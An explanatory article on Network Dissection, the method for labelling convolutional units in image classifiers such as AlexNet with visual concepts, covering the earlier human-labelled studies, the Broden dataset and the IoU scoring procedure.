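# Network Dissection: Labelling the Units of Convolutional Networks with Visual Concepts

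## Convolutional units and the question of what they detect

Network dissection is a method for naming what the individual units of an image-recognition network respond to. Researchers at MIT published it in 2017. The method runs a large set of pictures through a trained network, records where in each picture a unit is active, and compares those places with regions that people have labelled as lamp, grass, wood and so on. It then gives the unit the name of the label it matches best, with a score for how closely the two match.

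AlexNet, a widely reused network from 2012, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported that in a copy trained to sort photographs by type of place, unit 13 responds to table lamps. Each of the 2.4 million training photographs had a single label, such as kitchen, living room or coast, and no lamps were labelled. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already found such units by asking people to look at them. They suggested that the units emerge because a scene is largely defined by the objects in it, and a lamp is one of the things that make a room a bedroom.

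Another example besides lamps is the airplane unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They found it in another scene network, whose training categories included airfield, hangar and runway but no airplane. They then tested the unit on a separate collection of object photographs. Using only a threshold on the unit's highest value, they distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

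Calling a unit a "lamp detector" could be wrong. A unit that activates most strongly on images of lamps might be responding to lampshades, bright patches against a dark wall, or bedside tables. A few striking images are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### What a unit is

A convolutional neural network (CNN) predicts what an image contains by passing it through a series of layers. The input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, which are blocks of weights learned during training.

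*Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), works through a small case. The input is a 32×32-pixel image, and the filter covers a 5×5 patch in all three colors, so it has 75 weights. Starting at the top left corner, the filter multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant to give one number. It then moves along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. There are 28 positions across and 28 down, so one filter produces a 28×28 grid of numbers, called its activation map. Six filters produce six maps. Because the weights stay the same at every position, an object that moves left in the image produces the same pattern of values further left in the map.

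After the convolution, the network applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and extra layers would add nothing. The next convolutional layer applies its filters to the previous layer's maps instead of the pixels.

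A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, produced by applying one learned filter at every position of the image. Some papers call it a neuron, and others a feature map. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. Each produces a 13×13 map of 169 values, so the layer outputs 43,264 values per image.

Each of those 169 values depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. For a plain chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of this region as

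$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where k is the width of a layer's filter and s its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. In AlexNet the first filters move four pixels at a time, and two pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood) each double the spacing again. By the third convolutional layer, neighboring positions on a map therefore stand 16 pixels apart in the image. From there on each 3×3 filter adds two such steps, or 32 pixels, to the receptive field.

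| AlexNet layer | Units | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55×55 | 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27×27 | 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13×13 | 163 |

The input image is 227 pixels across, so in principle a conv5 value can draw on most of it. In practice, the region that matters is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured it by covering 11×11-pixel patches of an image in about 5,000 places and recording how much a unit's response changed. For the scene network, after the pooling step that follows conv5, the theoretical width is 195 pixels, but the measured width averaged 72. One reason is that pixels near the center of the field feed into the value along more paths than pixels at its edge.

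Network Dissection treats a high value at one position in a unit's activation map as a sign of something near the matching place in the image. This would make little sense if every value depended equally on the whole image. In deeper networks, the theoretical receptive field size is no longer informative. Araujo and colleagues compute 1,507 pixels for ResNet-152, several times the width of its input images.

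### The networks and their training sets

The work on dissection repeatedly uses the same few networks. They all date from the years when convolutional networks dominated computer vision, roughly 2012 to 2020 according to Li and colleagues. Since then, a different design, the transformer, has largely taken over.

- AlexNet (University of Toronto, 2012) has five convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers in which every output depends on every input.
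- VGG-16 (University of Oxford, 2014) has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 512 units in the last convolutional layer.
- GoogLeNet (Google, 2014) is 22 layers deep and runs filters of several sizes side by side.
- ResNet-152 (Microsoft, 2015) is 152 layers deep, with skip connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.
- DenseNet-161 (2016) passes the output of each layer to all the later layers in the same block.

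The original 2017 experiments used the first four networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal version, added DenseNet-161.

Three training sets also recur. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes, Places205 has 2.4 million in 205 scene classes, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365 scene classes. A dog unit is roughly what anyone would expect in a network trained to tell dog breeds apart, but a lamp unit is more surprising in a network trained on Places205, because none of its labels is for lamps. Researchers can train one architecture on either kind of data and compare the resulting units directly. With the AlexNet architecture, the top prediction is correct for 57.4% of ImageNet test images and 50.0% of Places205 images.

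### Inspecting units by eye

The obvious way to find what a unit responds to is to run many images through the network and keep the ones that produce the unit's highest values. Neuroscientists have done much the same with people. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, recall the best-known result, a human neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry whether the person saw her face, a picture of her in costume or her name in print.

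Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, collected the nine image patches that most strongly activated each unit. The patches alone could mislead. For one unit in the fifth layer, they seemed to have little in common. So Zeiler and Fergus also projected each activation back to pixels. They set every other value in the layer to zero, then undid each pooling, ReLU and filtering step in turn, using a record of where the largest values had been. For that unit, the projections showed grass in the background of all nine patches.

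They also had some evidence that the projections showed where in an image a unit was responding. When they slid a gray square across an image, a unit's activity dropped sharply as the square covered the region that its projection had highlighted. The word "grass", however, came from the two researchers looking at the result.

Other researchers used synthesized images instead of real photographs. In activation maximization, a researcher starts from a random image, calculates how each pixel should change to raise a unit's value, makes the change, and repeats. Synthesized images can separate things that appear together in real photographs. For example, when a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on a lawn, the grass may or may not contribute to the response. But if an image built from scratch to activate the lawn mower unit also contains grass, then the grass probably contributes to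 the response.

Without constraints, though, the procedure produces unrecognizable images that activate the unit very strongly. Researchers therefore restrict the search to natural-looking pictures, at first with hand-made rules such as blurring. Nguyen and colleagues used a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, and searched over the list instead of the pixels, which produced far more recognizable images. But they had chosen the search settings by how good the images looked, and they found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognizable its picture was. A clear picture of a candle is therefore not evidence that the unit detects candles better than a unit with a muddy picture.

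The images were also a poor basis for comparing networks. They got worse as the network under study became less like the one used to build the image generator, so ResNet's images were poorer than AlexNet's, possibly for reasons unrelated to what ResNet's units respond to.

All of these techniques produce pictures that a person has to interpret. A survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), calls this subjectivity a major limitation and notes that the interpreters are typically the inventors of the method. Nguyen and colleagues accepted the subjectivity because they saw no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is to people. Hiring outsiders to label the pictures helps with bias but doesn't reduce the amount of labelling. AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional units, while the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 alone has 2,048.

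### The method in outline

Bau and colleagues moved the human judgment to an earlier point. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect a broad set of visual concepts with human labels. They built a dataset for this, Broden, in which most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.
2. Run all of these images through the network and record each unit's response to them.
3. Measure how well each unit matches each concept, by the overlap between the region where the unit is most active and the region that carries the label.

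People still decide what counts as a lamp, but they do so once, when labelling the images, without any particular network or unit in mind. The comparison of units with labels is then automatic and is the same for AlexNet as for ResNet. It needs only a forward pass on each image, with no further training or backward pass.

The question also differs from the one behind salience maps, a popular family of techniques for marking the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision. Bau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that salience maps address where a network looks, while dissection addresses what it is looking for.

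### What counts as interpretable

Bau and colleagues define interpretability narrowly, as alignment between single units and concepts that people have names for. A unit is interpretable to the degree that its activity coincides with one such concept, and a layer is more interpretable the more different concepts its units match. At the far end of the scale, every unit in a layer would stand for exactly one nameable thing. The researchers note that nobody expects this of a trained network, and they want to know how far along the scale a given layer lies.

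Studying single units needs some justification, since a network could just as well store "lamp" as a pattern across twenty of them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the usual argument that units are meaningful to study individually because functions like ReLU act on each one separately, which distinguishes them from arbitrary mixtures of units. A unit can still have more than one meaning, and they describe a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Dissection would label such a unit with whichever concept scored higher and omit the other. A concept spread thinly over many units might not be counted at all.

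Interpretability is also different from accuracy, or what the paper calls discriminative power, which is how well a layer's values distinguish images. Suppose a layer has one unit for lamps and one for beds, and we replace them with two units that carry the sum and the difference of the old values. The next layer can recover both originals by adding, subtracting and halving, so with adjusted weights the network classifies every image exactly as before. But one new unit responds to lamps and beds alike, and the other to the contrast between them, so the layer no longer has a lamp detector.

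Unlike low accuracy, a low score is also ambiguous. It can mean that a unit responds to a jumble of things, or that it responds to something clear that the dataset has no label for, a limitation that Bau and colleagues acknowledge. If their dataset had contained no lamps, unit 13 would have behaved the same way, but the method would have given it a different label or none.

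## Object detectors found by hand in scene classifiers

Zhou and colleagues first reported the lamp unit in a study they released in 2014 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2015. They compared an AlexNet trained on ImageNet (the object network) with one trained on Places205 (the scene network).

Scenes suited the question because their parts are objects with names, such as the bed, lamp and side table in a bedroom. With faces, nobody knows in advance which parts a network ought to use. People talk about the eyes, nose and mouth, but the top two-thirds of a face might serve a classifier just as well, and a unit that responded to that region would be hard to describe. Still, a network could learn to classify scenes without learning to detect objects. Older scene classifiers had relied on textures or general layout, and a convolutional network is flexible enough to learn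 those too.

Zhou and colleagues first compared the two networks by running about 200,000 images through both, roughly half of them photographs of objects and half of scenes, and picking out the 100 images with the largest total activation in each layer. After the second convolutional layer, object photographs made up 55% of the 100 for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78% and 24%. The early layers therefore respond to similar images whatever the training task, so units peculiar to the scene network are more likely to be found in the later layers.

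### Simplifying images until classification fails

The next experiment tested which parts of a photograph the scene network needs to recognize the scene. A program divided a correctly classified image into regions and deleted the region whose removal lowered the correct category's score least. It repeated this until the network misclassified the image. The remaining regions were roughly the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms they usually included the bed, and for art galleries the paintings on the walls.

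Regions found by a program have no names, so the researchers repeated the procedure on photographs from SUN, a scene database in which people had outlined and named the objects. They could then count how often each object remained.

| Scene category | Objects that survived, with the share of images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
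| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96% |

Walls, like beds, take up a lot of a bedroom photograph, yet they survived in only 28% of bedrooms. This suggests that beds don't survive simply because removing a large region changes more of the image. A more serious limitation is that the program never reconsiders a removal, so a different order could have left different regions.

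The experiment also measures only the network's output. The scene network evidently depends on the part of the picture that contains the bed, but this could be because one unit detects beds or because twenty units each respond to some part of the bedding. Zhou and colleagues had to examine the units themselves to tell these cases apart.

### Estimating the real receptive fields

The researchers first needed to know which part of an image each unit responded to. In the later layers, the theoretical receptive field is too wide to separate a lamp from the bedside table under it, so they used the occlusion measurement described earlier. They applied it to the images that activated each unit most strongly, using patches of random values spaced three pixels apart, so that neighboring patches overlapped heavily. The recorded changes formed a map of each image. They then shifted each map to center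 the unit's highest activation, and averaged the maps. Without the shift, the average would be a blur, because the lamp may be on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next.

*Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study with some additions, gives the average widths for five layers. The name pool5, for example, refers to the output of the pooling step after the fifth convolutional layer, conv5. This output has the same 256 units as conv5, but on a coarser grid.

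| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Scene network, measured | Object network, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first layer, the measured receptive fields are nearly the same size as the theoretical ones. By pool5, the measured field covers only about a seventh of the theoretical area. Field widths in that layer vary considerably between units, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels. The two networks have fields of almost identical size at every depth, so field size doesn't explain the differences between their units.

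With these measurements, the researchers could show only the part of each photograph that had activated a unit. A person looking at these parts would have a fair chance of telling a lamp unit from a bedside table unit.

### Asking people to name the theme

The people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. For each unit, a worker looked at cutouts from the 60 images that had activated it most strongly, wrote down what they had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups. In the thesis version, the groups are simple elements and colors, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes.

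Workers chose their own words, because a fixed list might have steered them away from themes the researchers hadn't thought of. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers also included in each set three images to which the unit had responded very negatively. Workers could submit the task only if they marked these as misfits.

A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. The lamp unit, unit 13, had a precision of 84%, or about 50 of its 60 images. A unit for legs reached 96% and one for the ocean 93%. Units for pool tables (70%), dinner tables (60%) and shrubs (54%) were less consistent. Zhou counted only units above 75%, which excluded those three. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

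In the journal version of network dissection, Zhou and colleagues showed the 2014 descriptions to new raters, who accepted them for 194 of the 256 units in conv5 but only 126 of the 256 in conv2. People seem to agree more easily on descriptions of objects, such as lamps, than of textures.

However, precision is calculated only from a unit's top 60 images, so it doesn't measure how many examples of the object fall outside them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One unit in the network's first fully connected layer had a precision of 98% for monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images showed one. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch photographs, so 95% of them fell below the top 60, and 72 produced no activation at all. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs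 but also many more images of other things. At the threshold with the best trade-off by the paper's measure, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

That last figure is partly due to the rarity of monarchs, which made up fewer than one in 500 of the 721,536 images. Even a small error rate on the rest would produce many more false responses than correct ones. Gale and colleagues also classified whole photographs by their ImageNet label, whereas the 2014 workers judged cutouts, and a fully connected unit has no activation map to cut from. Their result shows that unit 13 could miss most lamps despite a precision of 84%, but not that it does.

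One test in the 2014 study did count misses. Zhou and colleagues treated the regions where a unit was active as a guess at where its object was, and compared them with the outlines in SUN. One of their two scores was the Jaccard index, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. They reported very high performance for many of the units. The Jaccard index later became the central score of network dissection.

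### Objects in the last convolutional layer

In both networks, the themes became more complex with depth. Antonio Torralba, a senior author of the study, told MIT News in *Object recognition for free* that more than half of the units in the first layer were tuned to lines or simple colors. Objects became more common in higher layers. The object network had more units for object parts, which peaked around conv4, while the scene network had more for whole objects and scenes.

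At pool5, 141 of the scene network's 256 units detected objects. Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a count of 151, against 59 for the object network. On either count, the scene network had more than twice as many object detectors as the object network, even though it was trained without object labels. Some of that gap may come from how the units were grouped, since a unit for dogs' legs counts as a part, not an object. But automatic counts later also favored scene-trained networks.

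Many objects had several units. The scene network had 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. A unit that responds to one type of lamp will miss the others, so its hit rate for the whole class "lamp" is likely to be low even if it detects that type well.

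The object network's units reflected its training classes, which include many animals. It had 15 units for dogs, or 23 by a count in the 2014 paper that includes units for parts of dogs.

The role of the other 115 units in the scene network is less clear. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training was incomplete, or that these units represent scenes in another way, through textures or parts. Torralba told MIT News that some may detect objects badly and others may detect "pieces that we don't know how to name". At the time, the team was retraining the network from scratch to see whether the same objects would emerge. Zhou and colleagues later reported that three retrained copies had similar numbers of detectors, which is a weaker result than finding the same detectors in each copy.

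### Frequent objects or useful ones

A scene network may develop units for particular objects, such as buildings and lamps, because those objects appear most often in its training photographs, or because they best distinguish one kind of scene from another. The most common objects are not necessarily the most useful for telling scenes apart. Walls are everywhere indoors but provide little evidence about which room is shown, while a bed is less common but is nearly enough to identify the room.

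To compare the explanations, Zhou and colleagues needed images with every object labelled. They used 8,220 images from SUN that covered the same 205 scene categories and did not overlap with the training photographs. They matched the workers' descriptions to SUN's object names by hand, counted how many pool5 units detected each object, and compared these counts with two other quantities.

The first was frequency, or how often the object appears in the SUN images. Its correlation with the unit counts was 0.54. The second was usefulness for classifying scenes. They measured how well each object class alone could classify scenes, and counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the unit counts. Squaring the correlations shows that, in a simple linear fit, frequency accounts for about 29% of the variation in unit counts and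 usefulness for about 71%.

Usefulness is clearly the better predictor, which makes sense because training rewards correct scene labels. A filter that separates bedrooms from kitchens lowers the error much more than one that just responds to walls. The object network also fits this explanation. It had the same architecture but was trained to distinguish different categories, and it developed dog units.

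The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an object that appears in many photographs has more chances to be the most informative one. The researchers did not report how well usefulness predicts the counts among objects of equal frequency. Variety could also matter. Buildings come in many shapes and might need 15 units for that reason, even if they were no more useful than lamps. A direct test would keep the photographs the same, change the scene categories so that some object becomes more or less informative, and check whether the network gains or loses units that detect it.

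The correlation also doesn't show that the network relies on its lamp units when it labels a bedroom, because the usefulness score comes from human labels on SUN images and involves no network. Testing whether the units matter requires removing them, which researchers did in later work.

### The cost of human labels

One worker would have to look at 82,560 cutouts, 60 per unit, to describe all the convolutional units of a single AlexNet. According to the journal version of network dissection, three people described each unit, which brings the total to about 248,000.

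AlexNet was a small network even then. With a single worker, labelling just the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 by hand would take 122,880 cutouts. Zhou called manual annotation "not scalable" because networks had grown from five convolutional layers to more than 100. According to MIT News' *Peering into neural networks* (2017), some of the newer networks were so large that the cost of analyzing even one this way would have been prohibitive.

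The labels also can't be carried over from one network to another. Unit 13 in a retrained copy doesn't correspond to unit 13 in the original, so all the units in each new copy have to be labelled again. Someone who wants to know when a network's lamp unit appeared during training, and has saved the network at ten points, would have to label the units at all ten.

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues argued that human labelling was unavoidable because no existing dataset had labels for everything from edges and colors to objects and scenes. To replace the workers with a program, they would first have to build such a dataset.

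## The Broden dataset of labelled visual concepts

Bau and colleagues combined five existing datasets to get labels for everything from textures to whole scenes. Each dataset covered part of that range. They called the result Broden, for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. "Broadly" refers to the range of concepts, and "densely" to the labels on individual pixels.

Network dissection can only give a unit a name that appears in Broden. The number of lamp units or leg units in a layer therefore depends partly on how Broden defines lamps and legs.

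### Five datasets and a color program

People had already labelled the images in all five source datasets:

- ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs from MIT, provides scenes, objects and parts of objects.
- Pascal-Context provides objects. Its photographs come from Pascal VOC 2010, an object recognition challenge.
- Pascal-Part provides parts, such as the legs of a cat, for photographs from the same challenge.
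- OpenSurfaces provides materials, such as wood and glass. It also names objects and types of scene, but Broden uses only its materials.
- The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) provides textures, such as "chequered" and "cobwebbed".

Colors are the only category without human labels. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released gives each pixel the most likely of eleven color names: black, blue, brown, gray, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. It uses probabilities from an earlier study of color names in Google Images, which estimated how likely each name is for any mixture of red, green and blue. The code labels each pixel separately, so it may label a white wall in shadow as gray.

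In their conference slides, Bau and colleagues give Broden's size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The paper breaks the concepts down by category:

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | A label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 | pixels |
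| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | DTD | 140 | the whole image |
| Color | 11 | color program | 59,250 | pixels |

The average color appears in 94% of the images, since most photographs contain at least a few pixels of most colors, while the average scene appears in only 38 images. A few unusual photographs can therefore change a unit's score for a scene much more than its score for a color.

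### Why the total is 1,197

The counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total. Zhou and colleagues repeat the table and the total in the journal version, and neither paper explains the difference.

The difference may arise because some labels belong to more than one category. One function in the code assigns each label to the category where it covers the most of the dataset, a step that would be unnecessary if every label belonged to a single category. A door, for example, could be an object in a photograph of a corridor and a part in a photograph of a car. "Door" would then appear twice in the table's counts but only once in the total.

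If this is right, most of the double counting must be between objects and parts. The code adds a suffix to the names of scenes and colors, which keeps them separate from other labels, and materials and textures total only 79. At least 100 names would have to label both an object and a part. A unit that matched one of these names would count as an object detector or a part detector depending on which use covers more of Broden.

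### Merging the labels

The five datasets have different vocabularies, so the same thing can have several names. Bau and colleagues merged the labels so that each concept corresponds to an English word. They used four rules:

1. Labels that share a synonym become one label. ADE20K lists several names for each object, which gives the program something to match.
2. Words for position, such as "left" and "top", don't count as differences.
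3. The program ignores 29 synonyms that are too general. One is "machine", which is listed as a synonym for "car". Without this rule, cars could have merged with any other class that listed "machine" as a synonym.
4. A label needs at least 10 images to be included.

The paper gives the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". Broden drops the position words and labels the pixel "cat", like cats from the other datasets, and "leg", like other legs. The color program adds "black", so the pixel has an object label, a part label and a color label.

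A unit that is active at a pixel on a black cat's leg overlaps with three concepts, "cat", "leg" and "black", and its activity on the rest of the dataset determines which one scores highest. If the unit is active over whole cats of any color, "cat" will get the highest score. If it is also active on the legs of dogs and horses, "leg" should, and if it is active on black cars and black shoes, "black" should. Some pixels have more than three labels because ADE20K also labels smaller parts inside larger ones.

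Merging gives each concept more examples, which makes its score more reliable. It also removes distinctions that a network's units might detect. A unit that responds only to cats' legs would miss every other leg in Broden, so its score for "leg" would be low even if it detected cats' legs perfectly. A unit that detects the left side of an object would have no label of its own.

### Labels for pixels and labels for whole images

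Objects, parts, materials and colors have segmentation masks that follow their outlines, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. For example, a photograph of a bedroom has the label "bedroom" at every pixel, including the pixels that show a lamp or the view from the window.

This makes some sense for a scene, since no particular region of a bedroom is the bedroom. But it means a unit can score well for a scene only if it is active across most of the image. Suppose a unit is active on beds and nowhere else, every bed is in a bedroom, every bedroom has a bed, and the bed fills a fifth of each photograph. The unit's region and the "bed" mask are identical, so their IoU (intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index) is 1. The "bedroom" mask covers the whole photograph, so the intersection is the bed, the union is the whole photograph, and the IoU is 0.2.

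This means a scene score of 0.1 and an object score of 0.1 do not indicate equally good matches. Each unit gets the label with the highest score, so a unit that responds to something typical of a scene tends to get an object label, if Broden has one that fits.

Textures have a similar problem. In the code, a DTD photograph can have several texture labels, each covering the whole image. If a photograph is labelled both "chequered" and "woven", the two masks are identical, so only other photographs can show which texture a unit responds to more strongly.

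Similarly, only DTD has texture labels. In an ADE20K photograph, a striped sofa has labels for its object class and colors but not for its stripes, and a wooden table has no label for wood. Because a concept can appear in an image without being labelled, its score uses only images with at least one label in the same category.

### What Broden leaves out

Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of concept that have no label in Broden.

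Some concepts are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. Corners could plausibly help a network classify indoor scenes, but people who outline objects don't usually outline corners. A unit that detects corners would get a low score for "wall" or "ceiling", or no label.

Other concepts are more specific than any label in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools. Such legs make up a small part of the "chair" pixels in the dataset, so the unit's IoU for "chair" would be low, and the method might not count it as a detector. The lamp units from 2014, which each respond to one type of lamp, could have the same problem.

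The gaps are particularly large for simple patterns. In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, Broden's colors and textures gave good descriptions of only a minority of the units that people could interpret. In the fourth layer, people described one unit as responding to "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk". Crosswalks have horizontal lines, but the label could lead a reader to think the unit had learned something about streets.

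These gaps all lower the count of detectors, but not by the same amount for every network. Most of Broden's concepts are scenes, objects and object parts from everyday photographs. A network whose units respond to shapes that Broden doesn't label would seem less interpretable than one whose units respond to furniture, even if a person could easily recognize both. Comparisons between networks therefore measure how well their units fit Broden's vocabulary.

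### Replacing human masks with a segmentation network

Bau and colleagues wrote in 2017 that future versions of Broden would include more concepts. In their 2020 paper, they instead stopped using human masks for the images they ran through the network. A second network, trained on ADE20K to label each pixel of a photograph, produced the masks for objects, parts and materials, and a program still labelled the colors. The score then measured the overlap between a unit's active region and the second network's prediction.

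The main advantage is that the images no longer need human labels. Bau and colleagues could test a scene classifier on the Places365 validation images, which are the same kind of photograph as its training images but were not used in training. They could also study a network that generates new pictures of kitchens, in which nobody could have outlined the ovens beforehand.

The new vocabulary has 1,825 concepts, against 1,197 in Broden, but it isn't simply larger:

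| Category | Broden (2017) | Segmentation network and color program (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | none |
| Object | 584 | 335 |
| Part | 234 | 1,452 |
| Material | 32 | 25 |
| Texture | 47 | none |
| Color | 11 | 11 |
| Stated total | 1,197 | 1,825 |

The 2020 counts add up to 1,823, and the paper doesn't explain the missing two.

Most of the new parts are artificial. Bau and colleagues gave each of the 335 object classes four extra parts: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object. This makes 1,340 halves, alongside only 112 ordinary parts. The halves restore some of the position information that the 2017 merging rules removed, so a unit that responds to the tops of chairs can now get an accurate label. Without the halves, the new vocabulary has fewer than 500 concepts. The new vocabulary also has no textures, so a unit that responds to stripes can only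 get the name of an object, part, material or color. Detector counts from the 2017 and 2020 papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones, and the network probably does better on large, frequent things such as sky and walls. Still, for an average object class, the predicted and true masks share less than a quarter of the pixels they cover together.

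These errors can lower a unit's score. If a unit matched the true outlines of lamps perfectly, its score would only equal the segmentation network's own IoU for lamps on those images. The airplane unit had an IoU of 9.0%, and it's impossible to tell from this number alone how much of the mismatch came from the unit and how much from the masks.

The segmentation network's errors can also raise a unit's score. That network and the scene classifier both learned from photographs of scenes, so they may have picked up the same false associations. If both mistook runways for airplanes, their agreement would raise the score even though both were wrong. The separate test of the airplane unit on ImageNet matters because people supplied those labels, and the unit still did well. Checking every unit this way would bring back some of the human labelling that the change was meant to avoid.

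The method can now use any set of images in principle, but in practice the images have to resemble ADE20K, because a network trained on everyday scenes is unlikely to produce useful masks for X-rays or satellite images. Generated pictures are an intermediate case. They imitate photographs but can contain distorted objects, and there are usually no human masks to check the predictions against. The concepts still come from a fixed list that people wrote, but later methods based on language models removed this restriction.

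### The data and code in 2026

Broden and both versions of the code are still public. The original project page was online in August 2026, with a note referring readers to the 2020 code for updated methods. The project page for the later paper (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) was online in September 2026 and offered the paper's models and datasets for download.

The original code is harder to run today because it uses Caffe, an older neural network library, and Python 2, which stopped receiving updates in 2020. Rebuilding Broden also means downloading six archives from the websites of the original datasets, any of which could move or disappear. Most users can skip this step and download the finished dataset, which is about 1 GB. That download depends on a single MIT server, though, and at least one user has reported that neither the site nor the file would open.

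*NetDissect Lite*, a lighter version from the MIT vision group's CSAILVision account, runs in PyTorch, a newer library. It uses the same Broden images and takes about 20 minutes for ResNet-18 and two hours for DenseNet-161. Its results differ slightly from the original's because it enlarges the activation maps with a faster method. The code for *CLIP dissect*, a later labelling method that lets users supply their own list of concepts, includes a script for downloading Broden that is based on *NetDissect Lite*.

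## Scoring a unit against a concept

Network dissection treats each unit as a segmentation model, a program that marks which pixels of an image belong to some concept. The region where the unit is most active is its prediction, and Broden's labels are the correct answer. Nobody trained the unit to find a particular concept, so the method tests it on all 1,197 and keeps the one that scores best. For AlexNet's conv5 layer, with 256 units, that means 306,432 tests. Bau and colleagues' released code runs them in about 40 minutes.

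### From activation map to mask

A unit produces a small grid of numbers, while a label in Broden is a set of pixels. The method turns the numbers into a mask in four steps:

1. Run the network on every image $x$ in Broden and save the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$. A conv5 unit has 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million over the whole dataset.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$, where $a_k$ is the unit's value at a random position in a random image.
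3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks. The result is $S_k(x)$.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold: $M_k(x) \equiv S_k(x) \geq T_k$.

Each unit needs its own threshold because activations differ in scale between units, so a value that is common for one may be rare for another. Each threshold is set to select the top 0.5% of the unit's values, so every unit's mask covers roughly the same number of pixels. In conv5, this selects about 53,500 of each unit's 10.7 million values, or less than one position per image on average. A unit with no clear preference still has a top 0.5%, so it also gets a mask and a best-matching label.

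The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighboring values with their weighted averages. Each original value sits at the center of its receptive field. In conv5 these centers are 16 pixels apart, so a mask is a smooth blob that can't closely follow a lamp's outline. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a unit may respond to something away from the center of its receptive field, which would shift the mask by a few pixels. Even a unit that detected lamps perfectly would therefore lose some of its score at the edges.

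### Intersection over union

Let $L_c(x)$ be the pixels of image $x$ that carry the label for concept $c$. The unit's score for that concept is

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars mean "number of pixels", ∩ is the intersection and ∪ the union.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 of the images' 1,000,000 pixels, lamps cover 12,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 5,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/15,000, or about 0.13. Lamps account for 40% of the unit's active pixels, and the unit is active on about 17% of all lamp pixels.

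The method adds up the pixels in the intersection and in the union over all images before dividing the first total by the second. Pixels where the unit is active in a photograph without lamps enlarge the union and lower the score, as do the pixels of a lamp in a photograph where the unit stays inactive. The score therefore penalizes misses as well as false alarms, unlike the 2014 precision figures. A large lamp also affects the score more than a small one.

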